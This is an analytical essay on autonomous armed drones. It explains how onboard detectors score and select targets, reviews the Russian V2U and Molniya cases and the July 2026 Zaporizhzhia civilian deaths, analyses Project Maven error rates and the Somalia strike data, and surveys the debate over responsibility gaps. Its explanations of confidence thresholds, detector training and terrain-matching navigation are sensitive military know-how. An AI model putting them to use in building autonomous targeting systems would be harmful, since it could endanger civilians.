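# Autonomous armed drones: accountability for civilian deaths and retraining after failures

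## How an armed drone selects a target without a human

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People build it, load it and send it off, but nobody picks the particular vehicle, building or person that it hits. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a July 2026 JURIST commentary by the legal scholar Elliot Winter, quotes the US Department of Defense's almost identical definition, which covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" means attack). Whoever activates one may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out.

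A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence or being a drone. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies as autonomous both a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone and the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The sentry gun counts even though a commander can switch it off, because while it is on it both selects targets and fires. Newer autonomous weapons include small, cheap drones that carry a camera and a computer and search for targets on the ground, sometimes in cities.

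### Who picks the target

Most armed drones fall outside the definition because a remote pilot watches the drone's video, chooses the target and steers. People under attack may not be able to tell the difference. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes how three aerial drones and two armed ground vehicles killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, without any infantry taking part in the attack. Human operators controlled all five machines.

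Radio jamming has pushed the Russian and Ukrainian armies toward drones that can fly the last stretch to a target without a pilot's control. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the radio link then fails. The Molniya, a Russian foam-and-plywood drone that at first cost about $300, has this software as standard, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The software follows a moving, high-contrast patch of the image without classifying it as a tank or a tractor, because the pilot has already decided what it is. Until recently, this was the only way either army used machine vision at scale, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

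Other software only helps people choose targets. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, merges sensor feeds to help officers decide faster. CSIS describes a similar process used by the Russian manufacturer ZALA, in which software on a reconnaissance drone marks objects in the video, people at a ground station choose one, and an attack drone receives the coordinates and a picture. A person still approves the target, though approving a machine's suggestion in a few seconds may not add much.

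Writers often classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until the person acts. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can attack without waiting for the person, who can still intervene. The label *out of the loop* refers to autonomous weapon systems. *Warfare* acknowledges that "on" and "out of" differ mostly in degree, since a supervisor who is much slower than the machine can do little to supervise it. A drone with no radio is easier to classify because nobody can intervene after launch.

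### One attack, step by step

Ukrainian analysts have reconstructed the outline of such attacks largely from wrecks, so parts of it are inferred. The detector works like other image-recognition software.

People first choose a launch site, a region to search and the kinds of object to strike. In the reconstruction that Meduza relays, an operator programs the drone to fly toward a gas station, for example, and the drone itself picks out the propane tanks there. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that an operator can also give just a direction and a type of object, such as the first warehouse along the way.

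The drone then has to navigate, often without satellite positioning, which both sides jam near the front. According to C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components*, the V2U, a Russian attack drone, appears to compare its live camera picture with terrain images stored before launch. When the images match, the flight computer can work out the drone's position and how far it has drifted. A laser altimeter helps the drone stay low.

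When the drone is near the search area, its software starts to examine the camera video frame by frame. Each pixel in a frame is stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a frame of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. The software feeds these numbers into the target detector, the trained image-recognition model that finds and classifies objects in the frame.

The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a detector that anyone can download. For a frame of that size, the standard version proposes 25,200 rectangles, nearly all of them useless. Each rectangle gets a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of any object, and another for each class that the developers trained, such as truck or fuel tank. The detector multiplies the object score by the class score to get a confidence, so a rectangle that scores 0.9 for an object and 0.8 for a truck has a confidence of 0.72. This does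 not mean a 72% chance of being right unless someone has checked the scores against similar images. CSIS writes that the V2U relies on contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, because its standard output includes a class label for every rectangle.

The software treats a detection as a target if its score is above the confidence threshold, which developers set by hand. Suppose a frame contains an army truck that scores 0.82, a farm truck that scores 0.64 and a second army truck, hidden under netting, that scores 0.58. At a threshold of 0.6, the software selects the first army truck and wrongly selects the farm truck, an error called a false positive. At 0.7, it selects only the first army truck. Any threshold low enough to include the hidden army truck, such as 0.5, also includes the farm truck, because the farm truck has a higher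 score.

If several detections pass, the software merges rectangles that overlap on the same object and then picks one detection by a fixed rule. It might take the highest score, the detection nearest the middle of the search area, or the top entry on a priority list. This sorting of a short list of numbers is the step in which the drone "selects" a target in the sense of the definition.

The drone then dives, and in each frame the software measures how far the chosen rectangle is from the centre of the picture and steers to close the gap, until the warhead explodes. The dive can go wrong even when the selection went as planned. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached its target.

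### Training the detector

To build a detector, developers collect images, typically thousands according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, and people draw a rectangle around each object and label it, for example as "military truck" or "person". These labeled images take the place of a written rule for what a truck looks like. The detector is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The small version of YOLOv5 has about seven million weights.

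The weights start out random or come from a detector trained on everyday photographs. The detector makes its guess for a labelled image, and a formula called the loss turns the error into a single number. A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct label. If a truck gets a score of 0.9 as a truck, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gets 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, which is about 20 times as much. Other terms in the loss penalise badly placed rectangles and objects reported where the labels have none.

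The computer then uses calculus to find, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 0.50, the rate is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The computer repeats this for all seven million weights, using a new batch of images each time, until the loss stops falling. After that, the weights stay fixed and the developers copy them to the drone.

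Retraining repeats the training procedure with more images and has the same limits. The detector can report only labelled classes, and the loss counts only errors on the training images. If those images don't include a certain kind of farm truck, the loss won't reflect how often the detector would misidentify it.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

The V2U is the best-documented case. It carries a Jetson Orin, a robotics computing module that the US company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. CSIS found that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had a modem for the mobile network, while those from October and November had no modem or other communication link. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. According to Gwara Media, Russian troops used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

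By July 2026 there was also an autonomous version of the Molniya, which until then had been the textbook example of a drone that steers itself to a target a person picked. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Beskrestnov described a wreck containing only a camera and a computer. He took this as a sign that navigation, target identification and attack were all moving onto the drone itself. There is probably more than one design. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies the computer in a recovered Molniya as a FlyCore board, whereas investigators found Nvidia modules in the Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia. Autonomy on this airframe matters because Russia uses so many of them, reportedly launching about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025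 alone.

If a wrecked drone has no antenna or other link, nobody steered it in flight, but this does not prove that software chose the target. The drone could also have used stored terrain images to navigate to a fixed point and dived on whatever was there. The code is better evidence. Ukrainian researchers say they found unencrypted data on a module, including the categories of object the system had been trained to attack, as The Insider reports. These findings come from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. No such data is cited for the Geran-2, a larger long-range drone. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reports that it carries a Jetson computer, which is only believed to perform target recognition.

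Manufacturers' claims about their own products warrant more skepticism. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that it had fielded any. ZALA credited its Lancet attack drone with hitting fast-moving naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought a person was steering the Lancet.

The best-known claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. In an account New Scientist published on June 10, 2026, he described a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began to search on their own, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. The operators had no control link or video. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a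 couple of soldiers, one truck", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

If the account is true, the test was the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). But Kyiv has not confirmed the test, there is no video of the attack, and the witness makes drones for a living. Even by his account, the later survey could show what had been destroyed but not how the software had selected it.

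Kokhanovskyy says the test was not repeated because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The ministry may be relaxing its position. Kokhanovskyy also mentioned talks between the authorities and manufacturers about looser rules. In August, Meduza, citing former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, reported that Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, with no known deaths so far.

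### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs autonomous armed drones like any other weapon, although states have not yet agreed on a treaty specific to them. Three duties under humanitarian law apply to every strike.

*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The output "truck, 0.82" does not show whose truck it is or what it is carrying. An attacker relying on the detector meets this duty only if the detector can reliably tell an army truck from a farm truck, or if the search area contains no farm trucks.

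*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, an army fuel truck beside a bus stop is a lawful target, but a detector trained to find trucks may give it the same score whether the stop is empty or thirty people are waiting there. Someone has to weigh the expected harm to those people against the military advantage of destroying the truck, and the crew that launched the drone half an hour earlier could not have known about them.

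*Precaution* means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A pilot who sees a school van pull up can turn away, but nobody can recall a drone that has no radio. Its users therefore have to take all their precautions before launch, for instance by setting a smaller search area, choosing an hour when the road is empty or raising the confidence threshold.

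Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether such precautions can be enough. According to Small Wars Journal, the law requires human judgment on all three duties. Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, quoted in JURIST, sees no rule that necessarily prohibits some reliance on machines. These positions may be closer than they sound, because a commander who relies on a machine has still judged, before launch, that it will perform well enough.

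When that judgment is wrong and a civilian dies, the usual responses from whoever fielded the drone are to pay the family or to add the recorded mistake to the training images and retrain the detector. If no person chose the target, it is unclear who owes the money, whether the family has a right to it or depends on goodwill, and how the sum should be set. If Beskrestnov is right that Russia uses the V2U to train its neural network, Russia already feeds combat experience back in some form. Paying the family does not settle whether a retrained detector will avoid mistaking the next farm truck for a target, or how anyone could know this before launch.

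## How autonomous drones come to kill civilians

An autonomous drone can kill civilians because its detector mistakes a farm truck for an army truck, and retraining addresses this failure most directly. But civilians can also die when the detector has made no mistake. The people who launched the drone may have sent it after an unlawful target. The detector may have correctly recognised an army truck while a family stood next to it, or the drone may have missed a lawful target and hit the house next door. These faults have different remedies, and several can contribute to one death.

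### Four kinds of fault

People can set an unlawful or reckless target. They choose the search area, the hour, the object classes and the confidence threshold, and any of these choices can make civilian deaths likely before the drone takes off. If an army trains a detector to find ambulances and sends it over a city to attack them, the attack is a crime even if the software works perfectly. Searching for "trucks" to attack along a market road at noon is reckless rather than deliberate, but the detector isn't at fault there either. The problem is older than autonomy. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the US missile strike on a school in Minab to people who missed or failed to record that the school was there. Retraining does not fix this kind of fault, because the detector found what its developers had labelled. They could remove the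 ambulance class, but someone would first have to decide to stop attacking ambulances.

The detector can misidentify an object, for example by mistaking a farm truck for a military vehicle. The training loss measures this kind of error, a difference between the detector's output and the correct label. Developers who recover the image can label it correctly and retrain the detector. An enemy can also cause this error deliberately by changing how things look.

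A detector can identify an object correctly but miss context that makes an attack unlawful. For example, it may label a surrendering soldier "soldier, 0.93", but the law forbids attacking him. Developers could retrain the detector to recognise people with raised hands, and program the drone to call off its dive if it detects one, or if it detects anyone within 30 metres of the truck. But this rule wouldn't protect people the camera can't see, such as a family asleep behind a wall. Nor can anyone label a frame "excessive civilian harm" from the picture alone, because that depends on how much military advantage the attacker would gain by destroying the truck that day.

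Finally, the drone can fail to reach the target its software selected. It may clip a building, lose the target behind a tree or drift in the wind, and its warhead explodes wherever it ends up. Retraining the detector helps if the drone missed because the detector lost the target during the dive. Otherwise engineers have to change the steering, the sensors or the airframe.

Any of the four faults could leave a burnt-out farm truck with a dead driver. To tell the faults apart, an investigator needs the drone's settings and its last frames, or at least the code.

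### The strike of July 6, 2026, in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented civilian deaths from an autonomous armed drone occurred in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. Most public information about them comes from a New York Times investigation that Meduza summarised. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators programmed a small drone to fly toward a particular gas station. Near the station, the software selected the object to hit, "most likely propane tanks". The drone crashed into a wall on the way and exploded, killing three people. The Insider names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

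Kramer's account of the drone's autonomy relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Meduza reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wrecks had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas. The claim that software selected the target depends on the drone's code, because missing antennas alone do not prove it. Ukrainian officials say the code listed propane tanks among the things the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

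It is less clear which drone that code came from. Kramer writes of an unencrypted chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", and Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also places the module in the wreckage of the fatal strike. The Insider places the Nvidia modules in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three. The reporters saw and photographed two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in those photographs were its own product. All the outlets named here retell the Times investigation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

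Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who is not part of the Ukrainian government, told Kramer that this "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. She seems right to say "would be". There is good evidence that Russia was sending pilotless drones with a camera and a computer at gas stations in Zaporizhzhia, but weaker evidence about the last seconds of this flight. The drone may have locked onto a tank and hit the wall during its dive, or it may have hit the wall while still navigating, before its software had selected a target.

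If the Ukrainian account is fully correct, people chose a target that was probably unlawful. A gas station is a civilian object unless its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres, to test its autonomous drones. It is unclear why these targets were chosen. Even if an army had been buying fuel there, anyone planning to blow up propane tanks in a city should expect people nearby.

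Nobody has reported that the detector misidentified an object. If it did pick out a propane tank, it identified the tank correctly. Its list of object classes would not have accounted for the danger to people filling up their cars, but the drone never got far enough for this to matter. It exploded at that wall because it missed its target. The steering method described earlier may explain the miss, since it keeps the target in the middle of the picture and does not by itself account for a building beside the flight path.

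Retraining the drone on this failure might well lead to more deaths. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone to Kramer as "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Its developers could add a simulated gas station with a wall beside it and repeat the exercise until the drone reliably flew round the wall. The next drone would then reach the propane tanks. The developers would record the failure as corrected, but more training images would not correct the most serious fault, which was the decision to attack a gas station.

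### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Retraining is meant to fix misreadings, which can be common even with a detector that performs well in tests. Suppose that 1 vehicle in 200 in the search area is military, and that the detector catches 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. Of 20,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 19,900 are civilian. The detector flags 95 of the military vehicles and 199 of the civilian ones, so only about 32% of the 294 flagged vehicles are military. A drone that attacks the first vehicle its detector flags will hit a civilian one about two times in three.

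A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of civilian vehicles can still flag more civilian vehicles than military ones, because civilian vehicles are so much more numerous. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged vehicle is military equal the odds that any vehicle in the area is military, multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. If the detector flags 95% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones, that ratio is 95. In a town where one vehicle in 200 is military, the odds rise from 1 to 199 to 95 to 199, so only about a third of flagged vehicles are military. In a convoy where half the vehicles are military, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 95 to 1, so about 99% of flagged vehicles are military. Developers who test the detector on equal numbers of military and civilian photographs would therefore find that 99% of its detections are right, even though most of the vehicles it flagged over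 a town would be civilian.

The 1% also has to be a rate per vehicle, not per frame. A drone that films a farm truck for ten seconds at 30 frames a second gives the detector 300 chances to score it above the threshold. The frames look alike, so the scores are far from independent, but a detector that is wrong on 1% of frames can still be wrong about many more than 1% of trucks. Programmers can reduce the problem by requiring several detections in a row.

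Raising the confidence threshold reduces false positives but also makes the detector miss some real targets. The table below starts with the detector just described and adds invented rates for two higher thresholds. In each row, an army launches 100 drones, each of which passes up to 150 vehicles and attacks the first one its detector flags.

| Threshold | Military vehicles caught | Civilian vehicles flagged | Detections that are military | Drones that attack a military vehicle | Drones that attack a civilian vehicle | Drones that find nothing |
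|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 32% | 29 | 60 | 11 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 80% | 42 | 11 | 47 |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 96% | 31 | 1 | 68 |

Raising the threshold from low to medium helps the attacker as well as the civilians, because each drone can strike only once, and a drone that dives on a farm truck can't attack the army truck further down the road. When the threshold goes from medium to high, the drones attack roughly ten fewer civilian vehicles but also eleven fewer military ones. That leaves 21 more drones with no target, each carrying a live warhead that has to come down somewhere. An army that cares only about its own results would stop near the medium threshold, where about one attack in five is on a civilian vehicle.

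These gains depend on real targets scoring higher than false ones, and camouflage lowers real targets' scores. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. If the detector in the first row caught 45% of military vehicles instead of 95%, only 18% of its detections would be military. Raising the threshold would then make it miss the hidden army trucks first, like the truck under netting in the earlier example. Retraining is meant to widen the gap between the scores of real and false targets, which moving the threshold cannot do.

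### Published accuracy figures

Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears to have published error rates for the detectors on its drones. The available figures come mostly from the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 with image recognition for drone video and later produced the Maven Smart System. Maven does not attack anything, but its detectors do much the same task as those on the Russian and Ukrainian drones.

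Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy drops below 30%. The first models' detections were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Manson also reports that the first generation's accuracy was below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%, according to *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of an Intercept article that draws on the book.

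Most of these percentages are ambiguous. "60% accuracy" could mean that Maven found 60% of the objects in the video, or that 60% of its detections were correct, and the worked example shows that those two numbers can differ widely. None of the figures gives the share of civilian vehicles that Maven wrongly flagged, which is needed to calculate the risk over a particular town. Kraus's figure is the clearest, because it describes the detections themselves. The comparison with analysts shows only that people identified objects better than Maven did on that test, and they were still wrong about one time in six.

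Relying on confidence thresholds can be unsafe. According to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson said that an experimental US Air Force system from 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. He blamed the training data. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have done little to protect people from the system's errors, because its wrong answers apparently had high scores too.

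### Whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm

Detectors make many errors, but so do the people and weapons they might replace. Ordinary bombs and artillery shells cannot detect what is below them, whereas a weapon with a camera and a detector can check before it strikes. Kramer reports that some experts therefore think weapons should eventually be required to have AI. Others point to human mistakes. According to Kraus, when a US drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Maven played no part in that strike, so this is a guess about what it would have detected.

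The best evidence for this precision argument concerns human failures. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) analyses thousands of incidents from about fifteen years of fighting in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how civilians came to harm and which problems AI might solve. In one pattern, attackers had not noticed that civilians were in the area of fire. Software that picks out people in drone video could plausibly help with this, since it can watch the whole frame without getting tired. But the review does not measure what happened once an army used AI. It also describes forces in Afghanistan that, without needing detection software, looked for safer ways to carry out their missions because their commanders had stressed sparing civilians.

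A warning saves people only if it leads someone to stop the attack. The Ukrainian companies that spoke to Military Times say they leave the final decision to an operator, in Matviyuk's words "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". For a drone without a radio, a programmer would need to write a rule beforehand that cancels the attack if the drone detects a bystander. The precision argument depends on such rules. A detector that recognises only propane tanks cannot trigger one, so it gives bystanders no protection.

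AI's ability to spot what people miss can lead to more attacks. In Barisha, Syria, in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the resulting attack killed two men. A survivor said they were his friends and were on their way home from work. Kraus accepts that AI could save lives by spotting civilians, but says the net effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because efficient targeting may tempt leaders to order more strikes. If a new system halves the deaths per strike but the army triples its strikes, total deaths rise by half. Evidence on the net effect therefore has to cover both the number of strikes and the harm in each.

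### Somalia before and after Project Maven

In November 2026, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tried to provide such evidence by studying US strikes in Somalia, using records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. The Intercept published the study the same day under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. The study compares the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny relays the study's counts, and dividing deaths by strikes gives the deaths per strike.

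| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum civilian death toll more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The increase in strikes is consistent with Maven finding targets faster, but also with the US government simply deciding to attack more often.

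In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). The designation removed the requirement that US forces have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm per strike, even without AI. An investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, also linked civilian tolls to the rules for approving strikes, but it too used Airwars data, so it is not an independent check.

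The two causes are hard to separate because the looser rules began about nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore contains roughly fifteen months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the new ones. Comparing only the nine months before Maven with the period after December 2017 would hold the main rule constant, but it would leave few strikes to count in the earlier period.

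It is also unclear how much Maven was used. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that they learned only later, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. Some strikes in the "after" period therefore probably did not involve AI, but the number is classified.

The counts also have weaknesses. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for including incidents reduce the chance of missing hidden US strikes but risk blaming the United States for other states' attacks. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the pre-2019 data, so the way incidents were recorded may have changed during the last year of the comparison. Official figures are not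 a better check. By the time The Intercept (2019) examined its record, US Africa Command had publicly admitted only two civilian deaths in Somalia, those of a woman and a child killed in April 2018. It had first counted them among five "terrorists".

Chance could also account for part of the difference. About 9 of the 64 strikes harmed civilians (one in seven), compared with between 31 and 34 of the 153 (slightly more than one in five). Even if the underlying risk had not changed, two groups of strikes of these sizes would differ by at least this much in roughly one of every four to six comparisons. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could therefore be due to chance, although the rise in the number of strikes is far too large for that explanation.

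Shabibi's narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, still holds despite these problems. Under the precision argument, civilian casualties per strike should fall, but the figures show that they rose. The figures cannot show that Maven caused the increase or rule out that it prevented a larger one, and the Intercept article acknowledges that other factors contributed.

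A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same area and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon has the records to do this, and it has rarely said which strikes involved AI. In February 2024, however, US Central Command said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It is unclear from the admission whether Maven made an error or correctly identified a target that he happened to be near.

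## Who can be blamed when no person chose the target

If a pilot steers a drone into a farm truck, an investigator can ask the pilot what was on the screen and why the attack went ahead. If an autonomous drone attacks the truck because its detector mistook it for a military vehicle, the programmers can say they never told it to attack farm trucks, the commander can say the order was to find army trucks, and both may be telling the truth. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person fairly deserves blame. They disagree about whether autonomous weapons create such gaps, and lawyers similarly disagree about whether anyone involved has committed a crime. Both disputes concern individual people, and a state or a manufacturer may owe the victims money even if nobody deserves punishment.

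### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people deserve blame for what a machine does only if they control it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes this control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

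Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adjusts itself to the building's traffic by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The operator never instructed it to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Neural networks make the problem worse because they store what they have learned as weights that nobody can read as rules, so people can only test them and watch what they do. Matthias doesn't accept good statistics as an answer either, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about the next ride.

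Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the best-known version of the argument for weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no error. It understands the situation and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom we should try for this war crime, and argues roughly as follows:

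1. In a just war, someone must be answerable for each death, and for civilian deaths in particular.
2. If the weapon chose the target, the candidates are the programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. None of them can fairly take the blame.
4. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow argues that someone must be answerable for killings in war, partly as a matter of respect. He says that killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His other reason is practical, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but objects to using a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

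He excuses programmers who warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, because whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. He also excuses them if the weapon learns from experience and does things they neither predicted nor encouraged, because blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more natural candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for anyone they kill. Armed forces prefer to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does.

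Blaming the machine makes sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires real suffering. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would not count as punishment unless we could feel sorry for it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up the opposite case, but it is hard to see how that case could apply to a detector that consists of seven million numbers. Retraining the detector changes those numbers without punishing anyone.

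Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be blamed themselves. An army that uses these weapons must then either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish officers for things they could not control.

### Whether the argument fits today's drones

Sparrow did not think his argument applied to the autonomous weapons of 2007. He wrote that they were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, which leaves the commander responsible. The V2U, the Russian drone described earlier, seems to belong in the same category. Its detector has no reasons or goals of its own, and it "decides" only in the thin sense that a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red (an example from Himmelreich 2019).

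*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to say a machine makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the machine does make real decisions, we can blame it, and if it is a tool, we can blame the people who use it. Sparrow's example of child soldiers answers this argument, because children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. But a drone's detector, which multiplies pixel values, is not much like a child, so the example does little to show that the same is true of drones.

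Matthias's argument fits better, since it doesn't require the machine to have reasons. But his strongest examples keep learning while people use them, whereas a drone's detector has fixed weights and is the same one the developers tested. The developers still cannot interpret the weights or test every possible scene, but that is a more ordinary kind of ignorance, similar to what people who sell medicines face. The argument would be much stronger if drones updated their weights in flight, or if an army retrained its detectors overnight and launched them in the morning without testing them.

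### Failures that nobody has to prevent

Simpson and Müller think Sparrow draws the wrong lesson from child soldiers. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they accept that some killings by children are nobody's fault, such as a murder by ten-year-olds whose parents could not have foreseen it. But they hold Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, responsible for what those children did. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, like giving a learner the car keys and staying at home. They think an army that sends out an autonomous weapon is responsible in the same way Kony is.

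Simpson and Müller find a different, smaller gap in responsibility. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its *tolerance level*. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But a once-in-300-years flood may destroy a bridge that everyone built, inspected and used properly. Making the bridge strong enough to survive would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere, so any deaths are nobody's fault.

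Under one proposal for dividing the blame for autonomous weapons, public authorities must set the required reliability and test for it, engineers must meet it, and commanders must stay within the approved conditions of use. If all of them do so, nobody would be to blame for any deaths that the required reliability does not rule out, which may be, for example, one civilian for every hundred combatants attacked.

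Critics can object that civilians never agreed to this risk. Roads and bridges at least benefit the people who use them, whereas an army that sends robots protects its own soldiers and leaves the danger to the other country's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example involving 20 million people, which they partly take from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
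|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
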